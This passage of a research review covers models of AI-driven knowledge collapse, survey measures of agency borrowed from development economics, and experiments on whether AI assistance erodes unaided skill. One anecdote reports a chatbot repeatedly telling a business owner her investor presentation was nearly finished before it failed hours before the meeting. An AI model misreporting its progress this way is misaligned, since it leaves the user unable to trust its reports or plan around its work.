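Under the model's optimal policy, the regulator first suppresses the AI's advice completely until people have rebuilt their shared stock of knowledge, then permanently caps the advice's accuracy by adding noise. A community with enough knowledge can skip the first phase. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so a moratorium of any finite length does not lower that average, even though patients would go without good advice while it lasted.

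The cap would also be hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no developer wants to make its product worse and that an international limit would be hard to define and verify. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, also allows for other policies that reduce people's reliance on AI advice.

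### Pooling, machine-made knowledge and older experts

In the model, better pooling of what people learn always makes each person's effort count for more, raises welfare and lowers the tipping point. Public forums, professional bodies and open repositories all pool knowledge, and Kallel and El Louadi favour supporting them because this doesn't require worse AI or a treaty. AI could improve pooling too, but in the model this preserves shared knowledge only if pooling improves very fast. With an elasticity of 5, each extra unit of AI accuracy would have to increase the amount pooled about twelvefold.

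AI can also produce general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues add this to their model as "synthetic data", a fixed contribution to the shared stock in every period, the zero-knowledge state disappears. In the example above, a machine contribution of 0.1 per period would keep the stock at about 1.4 even if everyone stopped studying. More accurate personal advice still lowers the long-run stock because it discourages effort.

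Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and systems in mathematics and weather prediction. AI can also help people share what they know, such as by turning a one-off repair into documentation. They are right that assuming a fixed contribution is too pessimistic if machine contributions grow as fast as AI advice improves. But for the ability to experiment, it still matters whether people can understand and use what the machines add.

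Another objection is that the people in the model all belong to identical cohorts that live for one period, and nobody's main purpose is to pass on knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, compares the missing people to grandmothers, who have long provided for and taught the young in human societies. Older experts who teach, set standards and correct mistakes don't do it for the reward that AI advice removes, so they would keep contributing when beginners stopped studying. Adding them to the model has the same mathematical effect as adding synthetic data, and zero knowledge is no longer a steady state.

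This is a good objection to complete collapse, but it's less reassuring about the next generation of experts. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) warns that today's gains from AI depend mainly on people who developed their judgment before it existed, while firms hire fewer of the juniors who would replace them. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a firm in which juniors become senior experts only by practising on tasks that AI doesn't cover, so they have less to practise on as AI covers more. In the baseline simulation, the firm runs short of senior staff in 2032, and the loss reaches 9 percent of its work by 2050. These dates illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast, because they depend on how fast AI absorbs expert knowledge, which nobody has measured.

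Kallel and El Louadi object more broadly that the model fixes the categories of knowledge in advance, so it counts skills that people lose but not new ones, such as judging a machine's output. They also point out that people have raised similar alarms before, as when Socrates warned in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. Past false alarms are a reason for caution about this one, but earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself.

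Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks the model is too optimistic. He argues that markets already pay well for predictions about particular people and poorly for checking and sharing knowledge, so firms have reason to push in the harmful direction. He does not estimate how large the effect is.

### When an AI learns from the people it advises

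Even if people keep learning, what they know as a group depends on how they combine it. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and then keeps revising her belief:

AI's next output = r × its last output + (1 − r) × a weighted average of people's beliefs

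person's next belief = (1 − w) × an average of the beliefs around her + w × the AI's last output

A low r means the AI updates quickly, and w is how much the person relies on the AI. The learning gap is the distance between the belief everyone eventually shares and the plain average of the original evidence.

Suppose a town has 20 bakers in the east and 10 in the west, and any two bakers are five times as likely to talk if they work in the same district. Without AI, the eastern bakers' evidence gets about 76 percent of the weight in the final belief, although they are only 67 percent of the bakers. If both districts rely equally on an AI whose training gives the east more than 80 percent of the weight, the learning gap widens. Giving the west extra weight can narrow the gap, but it can also overcorrect.

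A designer would rarely know exactly who talks to whom or who relies on the AI, so the paper looks for training weights that would improve learning across a wide range of towns. Practically no weights do this if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, because it keeps retraining on beliefs that its own recent output has shaped and so counts the same evidence repeatedly. Some weights work at slower speeds, and a fast AI could still help in one town whose habits the designer knew well.

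Separate AIs for separate topics improve learning on every topic in the model, provided the people with first-hand evidence on a topic rely on that topic's AI more than others do. Replacing them with a single AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. But nobody in this model gathers new evidence after the start, so it can't predict whether people will run more or fewer trials.

AI could also narrow the range of what people try. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who learn by imperfectly copying someone more skilled. AI reduces their average error but also makes their results more alike, which can leave fewer lucky improvements for others to copy.

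### What to measure

The option-value and knowledge-collapse models direct attention to four quantities.

| Quantity | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trial cost | Money and time needed for a usable result, plus what failure costs the person | Planning may get cheaper while equipment and reputation cost the same |
| Trial count | Trials that people start, stop and carry through, and who runs them | More failures may just mean more trials |
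| Learning effort | Hours of unaided work, and decisions people make before consulting an AI | People may put the effort they save into learning something else |
| Contributions to shared knowledge | Useful public explanations, and how many contributors quit | People may be sharing the same things in private |

The last quantity is hard to interpret. Catrinescu reports that new questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell from more than 200,000 a month at the 2014 peak to about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT's release and accelerated afterward. Programmers may be working out fewer problems for themselves, or they may be working them out in private chats and company wikis.

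Kallel and El Louadi propose separating these explanations by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and tracking several public sites and, where possible, private channels. They would distinguish people who stop contributing from those who contribute less, because they expect the first group to matter more for collapse. The case for collapse would be much weaker if public contributions held up after researchers accounted for moves between sites and channels, or if people used the time they saved to produce more shared knowledge.

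Such a study would estimate how contributions respond to AI. The threshold of 4 applies to a different elasticity, that of effort with respect to its reward, which is harder to measure. Later experiments that take the AI away give some evidence of reduced effort, but they don't measure this elasticity either.

Researchers should also record, for the same people, how many trials they run and what they contribute to shared knowledge. Ten bakers who each run one trial and tell the others the result will all know ten results, while ten who each run five trials and keep the results to themselves will know only five each.

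## Surveys of agency, from development economics to AI users

Researchers can ask people whether they choose their own trials. For decades, development economists have surveyed people, mostly women in poor countries, about their agency, because a household's income doesn't show who controls it. They have also tested how far the answers can be trusted. Most surveys of AI users draw on other traditions, such as educational psychology, and have been tested less.

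### Who decides

The Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover many poorer countries, ask a woman who makes decisions about her earnings, her health care and her visits to relatives. She can answer that she decides alone, that she decides with her partner, or that someone else does. These questions measure agency more directly than proxies such as schooling or land ownership. Alkire warned in a 2008 review that a proxy may represent agency badly and may also be one of its causes.

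Asking who makes a decision doesn't measure whether the person wants to make it. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2016) point out in *Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index* that a woman may leave large purchases to her husband because she doesn't care about them. The survey would record the same answer if he had forbidden her to take part. Similarly, a baker who gladly lets software set her prices and a manager whose head office imposes the software would give the same answer about who sets prices.

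The answer can also depend on which spouse the interviewer asks. A wife may say that she and her husband decided together to plant a new crop, while he says that he decided alone. One of them may be wrong, or she may be counting the discussion while he counts the final decision. Averaging their answers would hide this disagreement. *Measuring Women's Agency* (Donald, Koolwal and colleagues, 2017), a World Bank review with new data from sub-Saharan Africa, treats such disagreement as possible evidence of how couples act on their goals.

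Donald and colleagues divide agency into setting goals, feeling able and in control, and acting on goals. Survey questions about who makes decisions mainly cover acting on goals. For an experimenter, setting goals roughly means choosing what to try, and feeling able affects whether she starts.

### Why people do what they do

The Relative Autonomy Index, which the psychologists Richard Ryan, Edward Deci and others developed, measures people's motives. Respondents rate several possible reasons for something they do, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California, San Diego, lists typical wordings. "Because that is what other people tell me to do" is an external reason. "So that others don't think poorly of me" is an introjected reason, meaning a social pressure the person has internalized. "Because I think they are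 valuable" is an autonomous reason.

The researcher averages the ratings for each kind of reason and then combines them:

index = −2 × external − 1 × introjected + 3 × autonomous

Scores range from −9 to +9, and a positive score means the person acts mainly for reasons of her own. Vaz and colleagues give the example of Miriam, who took a factory job because her family pushed for it and finds the work dull and dangerous. She strongly agrees with the external reasons (4), agrees with the introjected reasons (3) and strongly disagrees with the autonomous reasons (1), so her score is −8 − 3 + 3 = −8. A question about who earns and spends her wage could have made her look quite independent.

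Each score covers one domain of life. Miriam might score +6 for joining a savings group and −8 for her job, and an average of the two would not accurately describe either domain.

### Indices and single questions

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index measures motives as well as decisions, property and time. Its original version has ten indicators in five equally weighted domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Weight of each |
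|---|---|---|
| Production | Input into farming decisions; autonomy in production | 1/10 |
| Resources | Owning assets; buying or selling them; access to and decisions on credit | 1/15 |
| Income | Control over how the household uses its income | 1/5 |
| Leadership | Belonging to a group; being at ease speaking in public | 1/10 |
| Time | Workload; satisfaction with leisure | 1/10 |

The index classes a person as empowered if the weights of the indicators on which she is adequate add up to at least 80 percent. A farmer who falls short only on public speaking and workload scores exactly 80 percent and counts as empowered. If she also lacks credit, she drops to about 73 percent and no longer counts. A farmer who falls short only on income also scores 80 percent, so the index can class someone as empowered when she has no say over money. Anyone building a similar index for experimenting would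 have to decide whether a high score on ideas can make up for having no authority to try them.

Self-efficacy scales measure people's belief that they can do what a situation requires. The General Self-Efficacy Scale has ten statements about coping with problems and surprises, each rated from 1 to 4, for a total between 10 and 40. The World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys, instead uses a single question, in which people rate how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal).

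Broad questions like these are cheap to ask and allow comparisons between countries, but they are much less useful for finding out why an answer changed. If a baker's answer rises from 6 to 7 in a year, the cause may be a better AI assistant or a move away from a bad landlord.

### How the measures performed in Chad

Vaz and colleagues tested the Relative Autonomy Index in a 2012 national survey of 6,232 women and 3,365 men in Chad. The answers separated autonomous reasons from pressure, but not external from introjected pressure. The researchers merged the two kinds of pressure and gave them a combined weight of −3. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.95 or higher in every domain, so a shorter questionnaire might do almost as well.

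Some wordings did not work as intended. Doing something for "a reward or a benefit" was meant to indicate external pressure, but in several domains, including paid work for women, people who agreed with this item also tended to agree with the autonomous reasons. That makes sense for anyone who works because she wants the income. The researchers dropped the item for employment, household purchases and group membership. A survey of AI users could easily repeat the mistake by treating "because it saves me money" as a sign of pressure.

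Reliability also varied from place to place. It is commonly tested with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer related questions consistently. ANSIRH, a reproductive health research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, lists values between 0.87 and 0.99 for the index in rural Bangladesh. In Chad, most values were between 0.6 and 0.9, but the values for household purchases were below 0.6 for all three kinds of reason.

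More surprisingly, the index was almost unrelated to other measures of agency. It did not correlate significantly with a standard question that asks people to place their own agency on a ladder. Women's scores in most domains rose with their satisfaction with free choice and control, but the correlations were at most 0.10, so one measure accounted for no more than about 1 percent of the variation in the other. Vaz and colleagues suggest that answers to the ladder question may partly reflect optimism or low aspirations.

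Earlier work found the same problem on a larger scale. Kishor and Subaiya, whose study Vaz and colleagues cite, compared 23 indicators of women's empowerment across 23 countries and concluded that the indicators were not close substitutes for one another. In pilots of the agricultural index in Uganda, Bangladesh and Guatemala, no personal or household characteristic, including education and wealth, was strongly associated with empowerment in all three countries.

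Because these measures correlate only weakly, a researcher can't treat the answer to one question about control as a measure of agency in general. Each measure could still be right, since the baker can have many ideas and no savings.

### When people get used to having less

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences and usually illustrate them with Aesop's fox, which decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. This is a problem for surveys because adaptation raises the score without adding any freedom.

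In Chad, men without jobs who gave more autonomous reasons for not working were less satisfied with their lives overall and with their dignity. Vaz and colleagues conjecture that men who had been out of work for a long time may have adapted to it and come to describe it as their own choice, but they didn't follow the same men over time.

Questions about motives are especially vulnerable to this problem because they ask whether people endorse what they do. A baker who used to enjoy inventing recipes might hand that work to an assistant, lose the knack and later say sincerely that she never cared for it. Her autonomy score for delegating would be close to the maximum. Alternatively, she might have discovered that she prefers serving customers, in which case nothing has gone wrong. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher could record what she wants to try before she starts using the assistant,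 then a year later offer her a free afternoon and some help with an idea she has dropped. If she accepts and enjoys it, she probably lost interest because she lost the ability or opportunity.

People's standards can also shift while their wants stay the same. Someone who has seen an assistant produce twenty ideas in a minute may rate her own imagination lower than before, although it hasn't changed. Vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people, help account for differences in how people use a rating scale. Suppose two bakers each rate their own freedom to choose products at 7 out of 10, then read a vignette about Maria, who must sell the first product her software suggests. The first baker rates Maria's freedom at 3 and the second rates it at 8. The second baker apparently uses the scale more generously, so her own 7 indicates less freedom than the first baker's. Repeating the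 same vignette each year would show whether her use of the scale had changed.

Donald and colleagues tested vignettes for measuring goal-setting. The method depends on all respondents understanding the character's situation in the same way, which is harder to ensure when some have never used an AI assistant.

### A survey of 21 countries

UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) is one of the broadest surveys of public opinion on AI. It covered more than 21,000 people in 36 languages between November 2024 and January 2025, with about 1,000 respondents in each country. Interviewers telephoned people in 19 countries, while respondents in Germany and the United States answered online.

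The main result on agency, described in the first section, was that people in the most developed countries expected to have less control over their lives as AI spread. The difference between phone and web answers could distort a comparison of Germany with Greece, because people often answer more positively when speaking to an interviewer than when filling out a form. This difference matters less for the expected drop in control, because each person rated the present and the future in the same interview.

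Only about 20 percent of respondents were using AI, according to UNDP, so most of the forecasts came from people with little or no experience of it. UNDP announced in May 2025 that 70 percent of respondents in countries with low and medium levels of development expected AI to make them more productive. Yet respondents in those countries expected to have about as much control over their lives in five years as they had at the time, so they apparently didn't assume that being more productive would give them more control.

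A second round of UNDP's 2025 survey on AI could show whether the forecasts were right, especially if it reached the same people. UNDP's website still lists only the 2025 survey, and its *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) is about people and nature.

### People who use chatbots every day

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants first recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, often going through their recent chats with them. In each city, four participants also gave an interview alongside a friend or relative, so the researchers could compare users' reports with what someone close to them had noticed. Twelve people gave another interview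 later.

Most participants said AI had made them better able to shape their lives. Beacock and colleagues sorted these gains into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and, least often, navigating large systems such as health care. Koh, a parent in Singapore, had known nothing about support for autistic children and now felt able to test whether a clinician's expertise was worth having. Lotte, a German flight attendant, said AI had enabled her to overcome a gap in her skills and make music.

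The people in these accounts tried things that had seemed out of reach, as we would expect if the hopeful claim about AI were true. The accounts also show that a feeling of agency can depend only loosely on results. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt that AI had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to more than 80.

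Rhonda may have been right to carry on, since one failure can be worth accepting for many successes. But how capable a tool makes someone feel is a weak test of whether their experiments are working. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, or may come from greater confidence without new skills.

Travis, an American participant who welcomed AI's help with data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Few participants felt that AI gave them any influence over employers, governments or the technology itself. This fits the distinction between what individuals can do and what groups can do, although it shows only how people felt.

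The largest gains in felt agency were among people who had unstable lives and used AI in many parts of them. Angela, who juggled several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called her chatbot an adviser and a big sister. Isaac, who had long felt in charge of his life, used AI often but noticed no change in his agency. Felt agency may therefore rise more among people who had little support to begin with.

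People's confidence also affected what they did when the AI failed to help. Lila, who doubted her own judgment, kept revising the same work emails with ChatGPT and blamed herself for the wasted time. Teddy, a confident salesman, switched to another chatbot when his usual one got stuck. His approach is closer to experimenting because he treated the failure as information about the tool.

The sample was small and consisted of people who already used chatbots every day. It left out anyone who had tried a chatbot, found it useless and given up, which makes gains look more common than they are. Google funded the study, and several of the researchers work there. The interviews show how users explain their own lives but can't establish that AI caused the changes.

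### Students and knowledge workers

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. Instructors passed the questionnaire on to their classes. The researchers kept 299 of the 392 responses after removing incomplete and careless ones. Students rated statements about their trust in AI, their routine use of it and their habits of thought in coursework.

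Students who used AI more reported less of all three habits the researchers asked about. Each coefficient below is the expected difference in that habit, in standard deviations, between students one standard deviation apart in AI use.

| Habit | Difference with heavier use |
|---|---|
| Reflection (noticing gaps in one's own understanding) | −0.66 |
| Critical thinking (weighing evidence and alternatives) | −0.41 |
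| Need for understanding (wanting to know why something works) | −0.21 |

All three habits matter for interpreting the result of an experiment. A student who doesn't notice that a result is puzzling has no reason to run a second trial. Students who were comfortable with risk and confident with computers were more prone to the pattern, which challenges the expectation that bold, technically able people benefit most from trials that take little effort. Students with earlier experience of AI were no less prone to it.

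Choudhuri and colleagues suspect a cycle in which AI use weakens these habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. They surveyed students only once, so they can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that students who never cared why a proof works give more of their proofs to AI. They acknowledge that the survey shows only associations and that students with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Heavy users might also judge their own thinking more harshly, as Travis did.

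In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked about particular tasks instead of general habits. They surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant described three real uses, and the researchers kept 936 of these. For each one, participants said whether they had thought critically and whether the AI had changed the effort involved. They also rated their confidence in the AI, in their ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output.

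Participants reported critical thinking in 59 percent of the examples. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. This is consistent with the result for computer-confident students, because being confident with computers is different from being confident in doing the work, and only the second helps a person notice the AI's mistakes.

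In their written answers, only 6 of the 319 participants described setting a goal before turning to the AI as part of their critical thinking, and 30 described shaping the request. Many more described checking the output, with 125 using objective criteria and 114 comparing it with outside sources. Some of this was small-scale experimentation. A teacher who wanted a picture about washing hands noticed it had no soap dispensers, changed her request and got a better one. Participants may not have thought of goal-setting as critical thinking, so the low count is only a hint that they spend less effort on choosing what to try.

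Participants mostly said that thinking took less effort with AI. This could mean that the AI had done tedious work for them, or that they had skipped a step they needed. The survey opened with examples of critical thinking, which helped people understand the questions but may have prompted some of the answers. About 72 percent of participants were under 35, so many of them probably had little time to master their work without AI. Nobody tested whether participants who felt confident they could do a task without AI could do it.

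### Questions for people who experiment with AI

Researchers can adapt the older instruments to fill some of these gaps. There is precedent for changing the Relative Autonomy Index to suit a new group, as Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta (2026), in *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy*, did for middle-class women in Delhi. A version for AI users could ask people to think of the last thing they tried at work without knowing whether it would succeed, and then to rate three reasons from 1 to 4:

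- My employer or the software required it.
- I didn't want others to think I was ignoring good advice.
- I wanted to find out whether it would work.

An independent baker who answers 1, 2 and 4 scores −2 − 2 + 12 = 8. A manager in a bakery chain who answers 4, 2 and 2 scores −8 − 2 + 6 = −4. But if the manager is curious about the product head office has imposed, her last answer rises to 4 and her score rises to +2. She now appears to act mainly for her own reasons, although, like Sen's Natasha, she couldn't have refused. The survey therefore needs separate questions about choice and ability.

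| What to find out | Sample item | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose what to try | Where did the idea come from? (I had it before using the AI / I picked it from the AI's suggestions / I took the AI's first suggestion / someone else chose it) | Read the chat, or ask a colleague |
| Whether she could have done otherwise | If you had wanted to try something different, what would have happened? (I could have / I could have, at a cost / I wouldn't have had permission / I couldn't think of anything else) | See what happened to people who turned a suggestion down |
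| Whether she could repeat it alone | Could you plan, run and interpret a similar trial next week without the AI? (yes / no) | Ask a random few to do it |

Questions about a recent event are less prone to memory errors than questions about what people usually do. The survey should also include people who have tried nothing lately, since they may have lost the most. But questions about inaction are harder to answer. In Chad, about 18 percent of eligible women didn't complete the questions on why they had no paid work, compared with about 12 percent for the questions on why they worked. Vaz and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they understand such questions before relying on the scores.

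The last item in the table is far more useful if researchers also test a small sample of people. Suppose 80 of 100 people say they could repeat their trial without the AI. When all 100 try, 50 of those 80 succeed, as do 10 of the 20 who said they couldn't. Only 60 percent can actually repeat the trial, so the survey overstated ability by 20 points. Confidence is also a poor guide to who will succeed, since 62.5 percent of the confident people do, compared with 50 percent of the rest.

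A company could then survey 10,000 users and correct the total with these two rates. It would have to repeat the test each year, because long use of AI might change people's confidence as well as their skill. The survey alone would show a decline in skill if confidence fell too, but not if confidence held steady. Surveys of business founders and users' ratings of conversations have the same weakness when nobody compares them with performance.

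Only the baker knows whether she wanted to try the plum bun or felt that she had to, so a survey needs to ask her, since a sales record or chat log may not show it. But she can't report on options that the assistant left out, so a survey of users can't detect agenda control. Someone else would have to compare the assistant's list with the options that other bakers had thought of, or that she had thought of before using it.

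## Experiments that take the AI away

In a withdrawal experiment, researchers take the AI away to see whether people who feel able to work without it really can, which surveys can't show. Everyone first takes a test unaided. The researchers then randomly assign people to work with or without an AI, and finally test everyone unaided again.

A poor final score is hard to interpret without the first test. Suppose the people who used AI finish with 60 points out of 100 and the others finish with 70. If everyone started at 60, the AI users learned nothing while the others improved. If everyone started at 70, the AI users lost skill. The first test also identifies people who can't do the task at all, before anyone gets help from AI.

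Both groups' screens also need to change in the same way. If a chat window disappears from only one group's screen just before the final test, the interruption might lower that group's scores even if using the AI did no harm. Researchers can give the comparison group its own panel and remove it at the same moment, so that both groups are interrupted.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone.

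Pay didn't depend on the score, a wrong answer carried no penalty, and anyone could skip a problem. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. The table gives the results for the final three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group / comparison group) | Skipped (AI group / comparison group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
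| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment has a serious flaw. It had no separate first test, so the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, along with people who failed an attention check. An AI user who couldn't do fractions could reach three by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the gap between the groups, and it could account for the whole gap. If the excluded people had been kept in and had solved none of the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55 percent.

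The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before any AI appeared and excluding people who solved none of them. Exclusions removed about 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the comparison group. The comparison group also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the AI group lost the AI. The gap in solve rates was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was 7 points. These are better estimates of the effect on fractions than the first experiment's.

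The third experiment used multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, and the comparison group had a sidebar of reading tips. The gap was larger than in the second experiment, but there were fewer people and the first test had only one question.

Skipped problems counted as wrong, so skipping accounts for part of each gap in solve rates. Even if the AI groups would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only 9 of the 17 points in the first experiment, 3 of the 6 in the second and 7 of the 13 in the third. The AI groups also made more mistakes on the problems they attempted. The evidence for worse performance is therefore stronger than the evidence for lower persistence, especially in the second experiment.

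Some of the gap probably comes from practice that the AI users missed, since people are unlikely to forget how fractions work in 15 minutes. The comparison group had tried every problem themselves and seen the right answer after each mistake. In both fraction experiments, one of the final problems exactly repeated an earlier one. Missed practice is a less obvious explanation for skipping. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do.

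At the end of the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. Another 27 percent said they had asked for hints or clarification. They solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, which was similar to the comparison group. These differences don't establish that asking for answers caused the worse results or that asking for hints is safe.

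But people chose how to use the AI, and their choices probably reflected their skill and motivation. Those who said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the comparison group. The AI can hardly have caused that difference if they didn't use it, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but it had just three easy problems, too few and too easy to separate good solvers from very good ones. Liu and colleagues accept that this comparison doesn't establish a cause.

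### Puzzles, code and school mathematics

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, randomly varied how much help the AI gave. They analysed results from 132 university graduates, who solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for 8 minutes, then with or without AI for 20, then alone for another 8. Once per puzzle, AI users could give up a few points to see the correct position of one object in one group, or three objects in another.

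Most people improved, and the median score rose from 1.89 correctly placed objects per minute in the first phase to 3.35 in the last. The AI that revealed three objects raised scores while it was available and made no significant difference on average afterwards. The AI that revealed one object didn't help while people had it, and its users scored lower than the comparison group once it was gone. This lower score is a tentative result, because a difference that large would arise about 8 times in 100 if the AI had no effect.

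Wu and colleagues suspect that the small hints interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzles much easier. If so, giving less help isn't always better for learning.

They also compared heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40 percent of puzzles, with non-users who had similar first scores. In the final phase, heavy users took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.2 of the 6 objects correctly, while the matched non-users took 78 seconds and placed 5.0. Light users did about as well as their matches. However, matching on first scores can't remove every difference, because someone who got tired or confused during the middle phase would ask for more help then and also do worse later.

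In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the price of help in a similar puzzle experiment. People asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse after the researchers removed the AI, and predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated what they could do alone. An employer who judges trainees by their assisted work could overestimate them in the same way.

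In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Shen and Tamkin asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Contractor and Reyes report in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) that the AI group scored substantially worse on a later test without the assistant. Developers who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who handed over the task or repeatedly asked it to fix errors.

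The library was new to the developers, so they failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these don't show lasting skill loss, or that engagement with the AI caused the differences between people.

In the best-known trial in schools, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues assigned 839 high school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, a tutoring version that gave hints prepared by teachers, or no AI. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. Contractor and Reyes put the loss at 0.19 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a 100-point exam.

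Students with the tutoring version scored almost the same on the exam as those with no AI. The Turkish experiment is better evidence about the effects of answers and hints than the comparison within Liu and colleagues' second experiment, because the Turkish students didn't choose which version they got. The result also shows that an AI can avoid harming what people can do alone without improving it.

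### Trials in which unaided work improved

Contractor and Reyes ran their own experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. The researchers allowed some of them to use ChatGPT or another AI, and about two-thirds of that group did. Everyone then took a short test without help. A week later they returned for a longer test and a new essay, again without help.

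On the first test, students in the comparison group answered 56 percent of questions correctly, and students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. That difference, 0.28 standard deviations, would move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later, the AI group was 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations. Their unaided essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations. Both of the later differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

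Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, since students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. They found no violations a week later, so cheating doesn't appear to have affected the delayed results.

These students learned more with AI, while the adults who practised fractions did worse afterwards. The difference is probably partly due to how they spent their time. The Middlebury groups spent equally long on the task, but the AI group spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. The material may also matter, because a clear explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but getting quick and accurate at fractions takes practice.

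*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI over whole terms with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied technical subjects such as statistics and optimisation. Instructors designed AI tools for their own students, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce the tools immediately and which would wait a term. The tools included exam-practice tutors, coaches that replied with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most instructors made students attempt a problem before they could see an answer.

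The researchers compared how exam scores changed in the two sets of classes. Students took the exams without AI, typically on paper and under supervision. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with the tools (95 percent confidence interval, 0.06 to 0.59). The researchers detected no change in students' participation or in how they rated their courses.

This is strong evidence that people can use AI for months without becoming less able to work alone. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. The instructors rethought their teaching as they built the tools, so some of the gain may have come from the redesign. Li and colleagues also had too little data to tell which tools worked best.

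Shorter trials have tested AI tutors more directly. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, took a test, spent an hour with an AI or human tutor, and then answered new questions. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. *StudentBench* excluded sessions in which students made little effort or often switched browser tabs, so the result applies to people who kept working.

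A trial of Medly, an AI tutor for school science, lost a larger share of its students. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that the tutored group averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, while the group that revised as usual averaged 11.39. But 33 percent of the comparison group didn't take that test, compared with 28 percent of the tutored group. The trial overstates the benefit if the missing comparison students were mostly strong, and understates it if they were mostly weak.

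To see how typical their result was, Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised trials that compared students who had AI with students who had none. The average gain on unaided tests was 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Three of the trials show how much results varied:

- In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classrooms took part in a trial that brought a guided version of Google's Gemini into half of the weekly lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations.
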